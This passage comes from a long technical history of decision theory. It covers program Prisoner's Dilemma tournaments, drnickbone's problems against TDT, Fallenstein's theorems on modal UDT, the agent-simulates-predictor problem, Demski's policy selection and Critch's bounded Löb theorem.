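| **nshepperd** | Used a variant of PrudentBot based on simulation, which often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |

Luck had a large effect on the original ranking, in which Margaret Sy finished first by a single point. Three people submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns, each averaged about 26.

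Random programs did well partly because the more elaborate entries ran their opponent's code to predict its move. A random program could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual round. Several readers pointed out that an entry could easily have checked whether its opponent's code used randomness and defected if it did, so the random programs would probably have done badly in a second tournament.

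These results are weak evidence about decision theories. The elaborate entries relied on timed simulation instead of proofs, and the one closest to PrudentBot failed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Its author had also removed the test against DefectBot, the part that would have let it exploit the three CooperateBots. No program played against a copy of itself, the case where an updateless agent has its surest advantage. Because only first place won a prize, entrants also had a reason to harm their rivals. Quinn's program waited nine seconds so that opponents that simulated it would run out of time and lose a point.

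If the scores are evidence either way, they support defecting, as causal decision theory recommends. Nobody entered a plain DefectBot, but selbram's program defected every time, and most of the programs that cooperated with it would have cooperated with DefectBot too. Selbram's program came second in the reruns, behind Quinn's, which defected against everyone except the CooperateBots. Defecting scored well because so many of the entries cooperated with defectors, which FairBot and PrudentBot never do.

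## Problems built to defeat a given procedure, and an optimality theorem, 2012 to 2015

TrollBot defeats PrudentBot by checking how PrudentBot treats DefectBot, so one can object that PrudentBot's payoff depends on more than its move in the current game. In May 2012, a year before the Scheme tournament, a contributor called drnickbone described two problems that avoid this objection. In each, a single player's payoff depends only on which box or boxes the player takes, and a CDT agent earns more than a TDT agent.

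### Simulating someone other than the player

The first problem in drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) is Newcomb's problem, except that before the player arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The other box always holds $1,000. The predictor explains all this to the player but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

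Slepnev's format for Newcomb's problem needs only a small edit. As before, 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

```
def world():
    opaque_box = 1000000 if tdt() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

In Newcomb's problem, both lines call the player's own code. Here, the first line calls the TDT program no matter who is playing.

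If the player is a TDT agent, the two calls run the same procedure on the same problem, so the player faces Newcomb's problem. It takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent reasons the same way and also takes one box, so the opaque box is full whoever the player is. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The TDT agent would still take only the opaque box if the smaller prize were any amount below $1,000,000, so a CDT agent can earn almost twice as much.

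In the second problem, the player may take one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor works out how likely a simulated TDT agent is to take each box, then puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one. A TDT agent's chance of winning equals the smallest of its ten probabilities, which can't exceed 10%. Its best policy is to choose at random with equal odds, so the money goes in box 1 and the agent finds it one time in ten. A CDT agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance as small as we like.

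drnickbone's problems formalise situations in which CDT earns more than TDT would in the same place. CDT also earns more than UDT if the predictor simulates UDT instead of TDT. These problems refute the remark of November 2010 for a single player and a predictor that can analyse code, as the hidden-minority game had already done for players who can't identify each other.

Some readers doubted that the first problem was well defined. If the predictor truthfully tells the simulated agent that it has already run a simulation, it must have run another one before that, and so on without end. The code avoids this regress because the TDT program reads the text of the world and reasons about it without running it, so the calculation can finish. The predictor can stay truthful by telling every agent, simulated or real, that it may be the simulated one.

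### Whether the two problems are fair

drnickbone contrasts these problems with an openly discriminatory one, in which the predictor empties the opaque box if it detects that the player uses TDT. There, two players who take the same box can get different amounts. In the first of drnickbone's problems, any player who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and any player who takes both gets $1,001,000. The problem is therefore extensional, and drnickbone considered it at least as fair as Newcomb's.

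Many commenters still thought the problem was unfair. One compared it to a problem whose rules name the winning theory. But the predictor here fills the boxes without examining the player. It uses a run of the TDT program, which would have gone the same way whoever was playing.

A better objection is that the players have different information. A CDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated TDT agent, while a TDT agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real player. On this view, the TDT agent's choice determines what is in the box, and the other agents only take what is already there.

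Another commenter removed that difference by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. Each kind of agent is now equally likely to be the one simulated. The average payoffs for a theory depend on what both theories recommend:

| Average earnings of a theory that | if the other theory takes one box | if the other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
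| **Takes both boxes** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT takes one box and averages $500,000. CDT takes both and averages $501,000, so it is still $1,000 ahead. But each theory earns $499,000 more by recommending one box than by recommending both, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT comes out ahead because, as in the hidden-minority game, it benefits from other agents' restraint. TDT's choice fills the box half the time, and CDT's choice never does. If TDT copied CDT, both would get $1,000.

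This example separates the standard of earning as much as an agent can, given how its own procedure affects the problem, from the standard of earning as much as any agent could in its place. TDT meets the first standard in all these problems and fails the second. Defenders of CDT rely on the same distinction when they say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A defender of TDT who calls drnickbone's predictor unfair therefore has to explain why Newcomb's predictor isn't.

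Fallenstein later drew a similar distinction between two tests of whether an agent could have done better. The first replaces the agent with a different one, and the second asks what would have happened if the same program had returned a different act. A TDT agent does badly on the first test in drnickbone's first problem. It does well on the second, because the opaque box would have been empty if the TDT program had returned "both boxes". The second test requires an account of what would happen if a fixed program returned something it doesn't return. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even for a program that always returns "Low", it is unclear what it would mean for it to have "chosen" High.

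Some readers tried to rescue TDT by changing its code slightly. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment containing the program's name, and the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob can tell that it isn't the simulation, so it can safely take both boxes. drnickbone worried that programs that distinguish themselves this way would also refuse to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma and become CliqueBots.

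The commenter who proposed the example answered that a program could consider both the code and the problem that the code faces. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program reads code that differs from its own by one comment, so their situations match and each can treat the other as a copy and cooperate. In the box problem, the simulated Alice program reads about a simulation of itself, while Bob reads about a simulation of another program, so Bob can choose differently from Alice. This doesn't help Alice, and it helps Bob only if the predictor reveals the exact code.

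Another suggestion was to count the simulated agent's winnings, which would give TDT $2,000,000 in total. But the predictor can end the simulation as soon as the agent has chosen, and the agent may care only about money in the real world.

drnickbone also asked whether a TDT agent that expected such a problem would want to turn itself into a CDT agent. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had claimed the reverse for a large class of problems, that a causal agent would choose to imitate a timeless one. A CDT agent wouldn't do so here, because it would lose $1,000. For a TDT agent, the answer depends on when the simulation begins. If the predictor simulates an agent that has no chance to rewrite itself, a player who switches to CDT beforehand gets $1,001,000. If the simulated agent faces the same decision about rewriting itself, it will switch too, and the player gets only $1,000.

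One commenter thought it more useful to ask which problems agents will meet than which ones are fair. Someone who wants to know what a particular player will do has a reason to study that player, as in Newcomb's problem. drnickbone's predictor treats every player as a typical member of some group, much as a shop gives credit to strangers because most customers pay. So the first problem resembles a situation that could occur, while the ten-box problem needs a predictor that sets out to make one procedure fail.

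### A bad problem for every procedure

The first problem defeats some theories but not CDT. If the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead, the opaque box is empty and CDT gets $1,000, the most anyone can get. But a game that penalises players for acting like a stored copy of an FDT agent can be adapted to defeat any procedure that always returns the same act on the same problem. The predictor runs that procedure on the problem the player faces, then gives the larger prize to any player who acts differently.

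This defeats CDT too. A CDT agent treats the earlier run as fixed and tries to act differently from it. But the agent in the earlier run also used CDT and made the same calculation, so both choose the same act. A UDT agent that can work out what CDT does will take the other act and earn more.

One commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. We can patch a procedure to solve the problem that defeats it, but another problem will then defeat the patched procedure.

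In November 2014 Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem, using the provability logic that Barasz and colleagues had applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein began by defining a decision problem and a decision theory.

- A universe is a list of formulas *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, one for each outcome from best to worst. *U*₁ means "the agent gets its best outcome".
- An agent is a list of formulas *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, one for each act. *A*₁ means "the agent takes act 1".
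- A decision problem *P* is a universe with blanks where the agent's formulas go.
- A decision theory *T* is an agent with blanks where the universe's formulas go, and every blank must be inside a box.

PA must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. The rule about boxes reflects the fact that the world may run the agent to determine its action, but the agent can only search for proofs about the world.

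When a decision theory faces a decision problem, its act must satisfy

$$A\leftrightarrow T(P(A))$$

where *A* stands for the agent's whole list of formulas. The fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, so every such theory has a definite act on every such problem.

A problem is provably extensional if the following is a theorem for any two agents *a* and *b*:

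$$(a\leftrightarrow b)\to(P(a)\leftrightarrow P(b))$$

The formula means that two agents that take the same act get the same outcome. Any problem whose blanks are all outside boxes passes this test, because the formula is then true by ordinary logic. Newcomb's problem passes when the predictor simply runs the agent.

Fallenstein called drnickbone's kind of problem "evil". With two acts and two outcomes, the construction starts from two formulas that compare the act of the player, *a*, with the act of a stored agent, *b*:

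$$F_1(a,b)=\neg(a\leftrightarrow b),\qquad F_2(a,b)=(a\leftrightarrow b)$$

The player gets the best outcome if the two acts differ and the second-best if they match. The rest of the proof applies to any decision theory *T* and has four steps.

1. By the fixed-point theorem, there is an agent *B* with *B* ↔ *T*(*F*(*B*, *B*)). This is what *T* does when it plays against its own stored act.
2. Let the problem be *P*(*a*) = *F*(*a*, *B*). The blank *a* appears only outside boxes, so *P* is provably extensional.
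3. When *T* faces *P*, its act *A* satisfies *A* ↔ *T*(*P*(*A*)). *B* satisfies the same condition, and the solution is unique, so *T* does exactly what *B* does.
4. *T* therefore gets the second-best outcome. *B* takes one definite act, so a program that always takes the other act gets the best outcome.

With more acts or outcomes, the same two formulas determine which of the two best outcomes occurs. No version of UDT that fits these definitions can be best on every extensional problem, however strong its axioms. But this isn't a reason to prefer CDT, since the informal argument applies to any deterministic procedure.

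### The optimality theorem

The day after publishing the negative result, Fallenstein published a positive one, a version of an earlier theorem for agents with bounded proof searches. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Soares had proved the earlier theorem that year, during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The theorem is about modal UDT, Slepnev's proof-searching agent written in provability logic. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks its acts in a fixed order. It takes the first act for which it can prove "if I take this act, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof, it takes a default act.

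This version has no separate chicken rule because the search order has much the same effect. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some act, it would also prove that taking that act leads to the best outcome, since a conditional with a false condition is true. The agent would then take the first act with such a proof. Soares and Fallenstein give the same reason why this kind of search can't find an option that it provably won't select.

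Modal UDT can do badly on an extensional problem if its axioms are too weak. Suppose act 1 is better if PA is consistent, and act 2 is better otherwise. Act 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove this, so an agent that uses PA can end up taking act 2. An agent that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, takes act 1.

The optimality theorem generalises this example. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that makes modal UDT do as well on the problem as any agent can, if we add it to PA. Let *f*(*i*) be the outcome for an agent that always takes act *i*. The axiom lists these outcomes for all *m* acts:

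$$\varphi = P_{f(1)}(\text{always act }1)\wedge\dots\wedge P_{f(m)}(\text{always act }m)$$

The proof is as follows.

1. The problem is extensional, so any agent that takes act *i* gets outcome *f*(*i*). The best result any agent can get is therefore the best outcome on the list. Call it *j*, and let *k* be the first act that leads to it.
2. If UDT takes act *k*, it gets the same outcome as an agent that always takes act *k*, by provable extensionality. The axiom gives that outcome as *j*. So PA with the axiom proves "if UDT takes act *k*, it gets outcome *j*".
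3. UDT therefore takes act *k* unless it finds an earlier proof, either for a better outcome or for the same outcome and an earlier act.
4. Suppose it did, and acted on the first such proof. PA and the axiom prove only truths, so the agent really would get the outcome in that proof. That outcome can't be better than *j*, by step 1. It also can't be *j* through an earlier act, because *k* is the first act that leads to *j*.
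5. So there is no earlier proof. UDT takes act *k* and gets the best outcome available.

The theorem looks less impressive because the axiom lists the utility of every act, so the agent only has to choose the act with the highest utility.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff soon showed that the axiom doesn't have to mention the problem. If we fill a problem's blanks with an agent that always takes the same act, each resulting formula has its true value at every level from some numbered level onwards. PA+1 excludes level 0. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, also excludes level 1, and so on. For each problem, every PA+*n* with a large enough *n* excludes all the levels at which the values are still changing, so it can prove the whole list of payoffs. The same result holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

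The evil problem for modal UDT with plain PA is an example of this. The table shows the act each version takes at each level, and the last column shows what that version actually does.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Every higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT with PA (the stored agent)** | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 1 | Act 1 |
| **Modal UDT with PA+2** | Act 1 | Act 1 | Act 1 | Act 2 |

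The stored agent takes act 1, so act 2 gives the best outcome. PA can't prove that the stored agent takes act 1, because the stored agent takes act 2 at level 1. PA+2 can prove it, because PA+2 excludes levels 0 and 1. An agent using PA+2 therefore takes act 2 and gets the best outcome.

The positive and negative theorems don't conflict. By the negative theorem, every agent does badly on some problem, because once its axioms are fixed, someone can build a problem around them. If the problem is fixed first, then by the positive theorem a version of UDT with strong enough axioms does as well as possible on it. How strong the axioms must be depends on the problem, so no single choice of *n* works for every problem.

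The positive result shows an important difference between UDT and CDT. Adding axioms doesn't help a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, because the agent treats the prediction as fixed however much it can prove. On any given provably extensional problem, a strong enough version of UDT earns at least as much as CDT. The theorem supports no more of the November remark than this, and even this requires us to choose the version of UDT after seeing the problem.

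### Opponents that look for proofs

The theorem doesn't cover problems in which someone acts on what they can prove about the agent. In those problems, the agent's act appears inside a box, the modal operator for provability, and two agents can take the same act even though PA proves it for only one of them. For example, one program always cooperates, and another cooperates if PA is consistent. Both cooperate, but PA proves this only for the first, so FairBot cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

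A game against FairBot therefore isn't provably extensional, although FairBot was designed to respond to behaviour and ignore irrelevant details of code. Much of the work on cooperation between programs concerns opponents like FairBot. The optimality theorem doesn't apply to them, so UDT's loss to FairBot, described earlier, doesn't contradict the theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares found a similar failure in Newcomb's problem after writing a program to calculate what modal UDT does. Their predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove in PA that the agent will take only that box. Modal UDT then takes its default act, whatever that is. They thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard, but found a mistake in the proof when the program's output contradicted it.

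UDT can't get the $1,000,000 in this case, because PA doesn't prove that UDT will take one box. If UDT takes both boxes by default, it gets $1,000, the same as CDT. If it takes one box by default, the box is empty and it gets nothing. A program that takes one box without any reasoning gets $1,000,000, because it is easy to prove from its code that it will take one box.

In a third example, UDT fails because of how it evaluates the act it rejects. Suppose act 2 always pays $5. Act 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take act 1, in which case it pays nothing. PA proves only truths, so any agent that takes act 1 gets $10. But modal UDT with PA takes act 2 and gets $5.

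| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Every higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act that UDT takes** | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 2 |
| **Whether "UDT doesn't take act 1" counts as provable** | Yes | No | No |
| **Payoff** | $0 | $5 | $5 |

UDT takes act 1 only at level 0, where everything counts as provable, including the statement that UDT doesn't take act 1. So at every level, if UDT takes act 1, it gets nothing. PA can therefore prove this conditional, and UDT takes act 2. The proof is another spurious one, because it describes what UDT would get from act 1 if PA were inconsistent.

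With PA+1, the agent ignores level 0, takes act 1 and gets $10. Fallenstein noted that one could design a similar problem for any stronger set of axioms. All agents that take act 1 are in fact paid the same, but PA can't prove this, so the problem isn't provably extensional and the theorem still holds.

Fallenstein considered this failure more troubling than the evil problems. When an agent can't prove what its acts would earn, we know not to expect much from it. Here it has a proof about each act and no sign that either proof is misleading. It also fails when judged by what would have happened if the same program had acted differently, a test on which UDT does well in its evil problem. PA proofs about what would have happened support the agent's choice of the $5, although taking the $10 seems plainly better.

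### Telling the agent what its competitor does

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the work on FairBot, thought UDT might still be optimal in some sense. He first observed that the simplest evil problem becomes harmless if the agent can choose at random and the predictor can't foresee the result. With two acts, an agent that tosses a coin matches the stored run half the time. No other agent can do better, because it can't predict the stored run's coin toss either.

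Christiano then proposed a weaker standard, in which UDT is told what a competitor does and must then do at least as well on any extensional problem. It seemed to him that UDT ought to meet this standard, and that essentially no other theory would.

Fallenstein replied that drnickbone's ten-box problem already dealt with randomness. The predictor puts the prize in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, so the agent has at most a one in ten chance of finding it, however it randomises.

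Christiano answered that this problem relied on a computational trick. To find the prize, the CDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent does and then think a little further. Unsurprisingly, an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. The UDT agent could take the same box and win too if someone told it which box the CDT agent would take. On this view, the CDT agent won because it knew something the UDT agent didn't, not because it was wiser.

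Christiano also wondered whether the problem depended on a sudden jump in the predictor's behaviour. When all ten probabilities are equal, the prize goes in box 1, but a tiny change in one of them can move it to another box. A commenter on the original post had suggested that the difficulty would go away if the predictor had to estimate the probabilities from repeated trials, because it couldn't detect an exact tie. drnickbone replied that the predictor could instead prove the tie by analysing the code, or treat nearly equal frequencies as equal.

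Christiano then found a counterexample to the weaker standard, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent that has been told what the CDT agent does. The chance that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 equals the chance that this UDT agent takes only the opaque box.

Suppose the informed agent takes one box with probability *p*. The real UDT agent has the same information and runs the same procedure, so it also takes one box with probability *p*. It takes both, and collects the extra $1,000, with probability 1 − *p*. Its average payoff is

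$$1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

This is largest when *p* = 1. The UDT agent therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000, even though it knows that the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the UDT agent's policy were to copy the CDT agent, the opaque box would be empty and the UDT agent would get $1,000.

Neither of Christiano's explanations fits this case, because the UDT agent isn't missing any information about its competitor and the chance that the box is full changes smoothly with *p*. The ten-box problem can be adapted in the same way, by telling the simulated UDT agent that the CDT agent takes box 1. The best policy is still to choose each of the ten boxes with equal probability, so the money goes in box 1 and the informed UDT agent finds it only 10% of the time.

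The weaker standard therefore fails for some extensional problems. UDT can copy the competitor's act, but it can't get the competitor's payoff if the box's contents depend on whether UDT would copy that act.

### Dominance over a limited class of problems

Another way to save a claim of superiority is to limit the problems it covers. In the thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), Daniel Hintze defined one procedure as dominating another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. Hintze measured performance by expected utility before the agent enters the problem, and argued that TDT dominates CDT and UDT dominates TDT.

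This conclusion can't extend to all extensional problems. In drnickbone's first problem, CDT gets the largest possible payoff and TDT gets $1,000 less. CDT also wins in the matching problem built around UDT. Anyone claiming dominance over CDT therefore has to exclude such problems for a reason that doesn't also exclude Newcomb's problem.

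## Agents with limited computing power, 2011 to 2019

The theorems of 2014 describe agents that can search proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and its opponent may stop sooner or later than it does. A longer search can leave an updateless agent worse off. In April 2010, the AI researcher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which it costs the agent almost a million dollars. Slepnev worked out a formal version and published the problem in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

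### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher's predictor has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's code to the end, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent can run the predictor's code and find out what it predicted.

The program for this problem differs from Slepnev's first model only in having a separate predictor. As before, 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

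```
def predictor():
    if short_proof_exists("agent() == 1"):
        return 1
    return 2

def world():
    opaque_box = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

The predictor has a short proof search but uses the strong axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound. The agent uses PA, with a search long enough to trace every step of the predictor's run. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and, as soon as it can prove that an act leads to the payoff it is checking, takes that act.

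1. The predictor always stops, so PA can prove what it returns by writing out its whole run. The agent's search is long enough to include that proof.
2. If the predictor returns 1, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. No payoff is higher, so it takes both.
3. If the predictor returns 2, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 and that taking one pays nothing. It takes both.
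4. So the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can't have proved otherwise if ZFC is sound, so it returns 2. The opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

As in Slepnev's first model, misleading proofs can't change this result, because if the agent acted on one, PA would have proved a falsehood. This reasoning can be written as a short proof in ZFC, so the weak predictor can predict what the strong agent will do.

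A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because predicting its choice from its code takes very little computation. An updateless agent with less computing power can also get $1,000,000 if we swap the two methods of proof, so that the agent searches only short proofs in ZFC and the predictor uses PA with a search long enough to trace the agent's run.

1. If the agent takes one box, the predictor can prove it by tracing the run. If the predictor proves that the agent takes one box, it does, because PA is sound.
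2. ZFC has a short proof of both facts, so the agent can prove that the prediction matches its act. It can then prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. It looks first for a way to get $1,001,000. That would require a wrong prediction, so it finds no proof. It then finds the proof for $1,000,000 and takes one box.

A CDT agent takes both boxes in either version, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

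| Agent | Takes | Earns |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent** | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| **UDT agent that can trace the predictor** | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| **UDT agent that the predictor can trace** | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **Program that always takes one box** | One box | $1,000,000 |

The strong UDT agent therefore ties with CDT, losing an advantage that UDT has in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. This isn't a counterexample to the November 2010 remark, since CDT never earns more.

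The program game has the same difficulty. Suppose a strong UDT agent plays a FairBot whose proof search is much shorter. The agent can trace FairBot's run and prove which move FairBot makes. Defecting earns more against either move, so the agent defects. FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too, and both earn 1. A CDT program would also earn 1 against this FairBot, while an unconditional cooperator would earn 3. Dai and others had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas of this kind, and Drescher distilled the predictor problem from them.

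### What the strong agent gets wrong

One commenter thought the predictor had an unfair advantage because its axioms prove that the agent's axioms are consistent, while the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's are. They can't both have this advantage, since two theories that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent. Another participant conceded that an agent might be right to take both boxes if it has no assurance that the predictor reasons consistently. It still seemed worrying that PA proves one-boxing would pay nothing, even though any program simple enough for the predictor to recognise as a one-boxer gets the million.

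A third commenter compared the agent's position to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most people who take both boxes in this version leave with $1,000, and almost all who take one leave with a million. UDT as Dai defined it takes one box, because it chooses its policy before seeing what the boxes contain.

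The proof-based agent falls short of that standard because it revises its policy after a calculation, though not after an observation. Once it has worked out the predictor's output, it treats that output as fixed, as CDT would from the start. To be updateless about calculations too, an agent would have to choose its policy as if it hadn't yet done them.

Stronger axioms don't reliably solve the problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a modal UDT agent that adds a consistency axiom each time its search fails, so that its later searches can prove that the earlier ones found nothing. A predictor with even stronger axioms than the agent's can't always predict what it will do. In some problems where the predictor does predict the agent, a program that always takes the same act still earns more.

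Exhaustive search causes a further difficulty when the predictor simulates the agent instead of looking for proofs. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent for *N* steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished. Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle gets the million if *N* is large enough, because the oracle does the hard work instantly. An agent without an oracle can fail however large *N* is:

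1. Suppose *N* is a random number with no description shorter than its own digits. The predictor's code has to contain *N*, so it is more than log *N* bits long.
2. A proof about the world has to quote the world's code, so it is also longer than log *N*.
3. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so an exhaustive search takes more than *N* steps. The predictor gives up on the agent before it finds the proof.

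The agent can succeed if *N* is enormous but has a short definition, such as a few stacked exponentials. To do so, it must reason about both its action and its own running time, and stop soon enough for the predictor to see the result.

### Choosing a policy early

Several participants suggested that the agent should decide before it had traced the predictor. One asked whether the agent could prove that any proof above a certain length leads to only $1,000, and then prefer a shorter one. Slepnev's formal agent couldn't do this because it had no way to ignore a proof it had already found.

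Another proposed algorithm settles its choice early, when it proves how the predictor would respond. Critics tested it on problems where the agent needs to simulate the predictor for some other reason. If the agent must also output the simulation's result, it has to split its output into parts and settle the box choice first. The proposer thought a modified algorithm could do this, but had no good answer for a problem in which the agent needs the simulation's result as a key.

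Abram Demski developed the idea of choosing a policy early in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a December 2017 post. Demski's agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements much as a betting market would, and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy to turn the improved probabilities into an action.

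In the agent simulates predictor problem, the early stage must be short enough for the predictor to reproduce, so that it can work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it. At that stage the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it can expect a policy of one-boxing to make the predictor fill the box. The agent chooses that policy and keeps to it after it has enough computing power to determine what is in the box.

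The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence in one-boxing, the agent always takes one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and average about $1,000,050, because it collects the extra $1,000 in almost 5% of cases.

Demski called the method a dirty trick but said it solves more problems at once than any other known trick. Its main weakness is that nobody has a principled way to decide how long the early stage should last. If the stage is too short, the agent chooses a policy based on wild beliefs, and if it is too long, the agent has already learned the fact it was supposed to ignore.

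The trade-off appears in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a hard calculation, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that chooses its policy before it can do the calculation will agree to pay. To make it pay when the calculation is easier, we have to shorten the early stage, when it chooses its policy. The agent must then take seriously other possibilities that a little more thought would rule out, and it takes longer to reach sensible policies in every other problem.

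The method appears to fail outright in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment, meaning on one of the rare steps when it acts at random in order to learn. The agent eventually concludes, by an argument similar to Löb's theorem, that crossing is bad, and stops crossing except as an experiment. Demski had only sketched the proof, but was fairly sure that changing the length of the early stage wouldn't help as long as it still grows with the agent's computing power.

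Another drawback is that the agent can't keep thinking about which policy to use. A good early policy might include instructions for finding and imitating better ones, but nothing guarantees this. Demski also didn't know what would happen when two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if their early stages differ in length. One plausible strategy is to cooperate slightly more often than one expects the other player to. Two agents that do this drift towards full cooperation, but it isn't an equilibrium, because each would gain by cooperating a little less.

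### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The special-purpose programs depend less on such choices. FairBot looks for one proof and cooperates if it finds it, so the main question is whether that proof still exists within a finite limit. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that it does when the limit is large enough. A journal version followed in 2019.

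Let FairBot*ₖ* be a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most *k* characters. Two of them cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both should search up to the limit, find nothing and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none answered correctly at first.

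Write □*ₖP* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters". Critch's theorem concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*, and a proof limit *f*(*k*) that depends on it:

$$\text{if }\ \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),\ \text{ then }\ \vdash \forall k>\hat{k}\;\,p(k)\ \text{ for some }\hat{k}$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the proof system proves what follows. Unlike the original theorem, this one requires that a proof within the limit be enough, and its conclusion holds only above some threshold.

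The theorem also requires *f*(*k*) to grow faster than *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*, where *E*(*n*) is the number of characters the system needs to prove that a given *n*-character proof exists. The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular *k* has to include that number, and writing it takes about log *k* digits (20 binary digits for a million). Critch expects *E* to grow in proportion to *n* in a well-designed proof system, in which case *f* only has to grow faster than log *k*.

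The proof follows the ten-line derivation of Löb's theorem but also tracks proof lengths, measured in characters. It uses a second limit, *g*(*k*), which grows faster than log *k* but slowly enough that *E*(*g*(*k*)) stays well below *f*(*k*).

1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement *S*(*k*) equivalent to "if *S*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)". A single proof of fixed length establishes this for all *k*.
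2. Suppose *S*(*k*) does have a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters. The system can prove that this proof exists, in at most *E*(*g*(*k*)) characters.
3. Combine the two proofs with line 1. The result is a proof of *p*(*k*) whose length is about *g*(*k*) + *E*(*g*(*k*)), plus a multiple of log *k*. For large *k* this is less than *f*(*k*).
4. By the condition of the theorem, *p*(*k*) is then true. So if *S*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, *p*(*k*) holds, which is what *S*(*k*) asserts.
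5. Lines 2 to 4 are a single proof of *S*(*k*) for all large *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only a multiple of log *k* characters, so for large *k* the result fits within *g*(*k*).
6. *S*(*k*) therefore has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, and by line 4 *p*(*k*) is true.

Line 5 completes the step that Slepnev only sketched in 2010, where the proof of a statement has to fit within a limit that the statement itself mentions.

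For FairBot, let *p*(*k*) be "FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with FairBot*ₖ*" and let *f*(*k*) be *k*. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition follows directly from the code. The theorem implies that FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with itself for every *k* above the threshold, and the payoffs are the same as for two unbounded FairBots.

Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it must allow longer proofs against opponents with longer code, because the proof has to include the opponent's own limit, which is part of that code. In an efficient proof system, this allowance needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are high enough.

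Critch considered this a challenge to CDT. If two FairBots display their moves at the same time on separate computers, neither display affects the other, so a causal analysis implies that each would gain by switching to "defect". Critch answered that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, and that the benefit of cooperating has an earlier cause, the opponent's reading of the program's code. The 2010 critic's distinction between programmer and program still applies.

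The theorem makes cooperation possible for programs that could in principle run, but it gives no figure for the threshold. It also covers less than the unbounded theory. Critch thought the other modal agents would probably have bounded counterparts. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that nobody had yet proved the bounded versions of its results, including those for PrudentBot.

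### Cooperation by simulation

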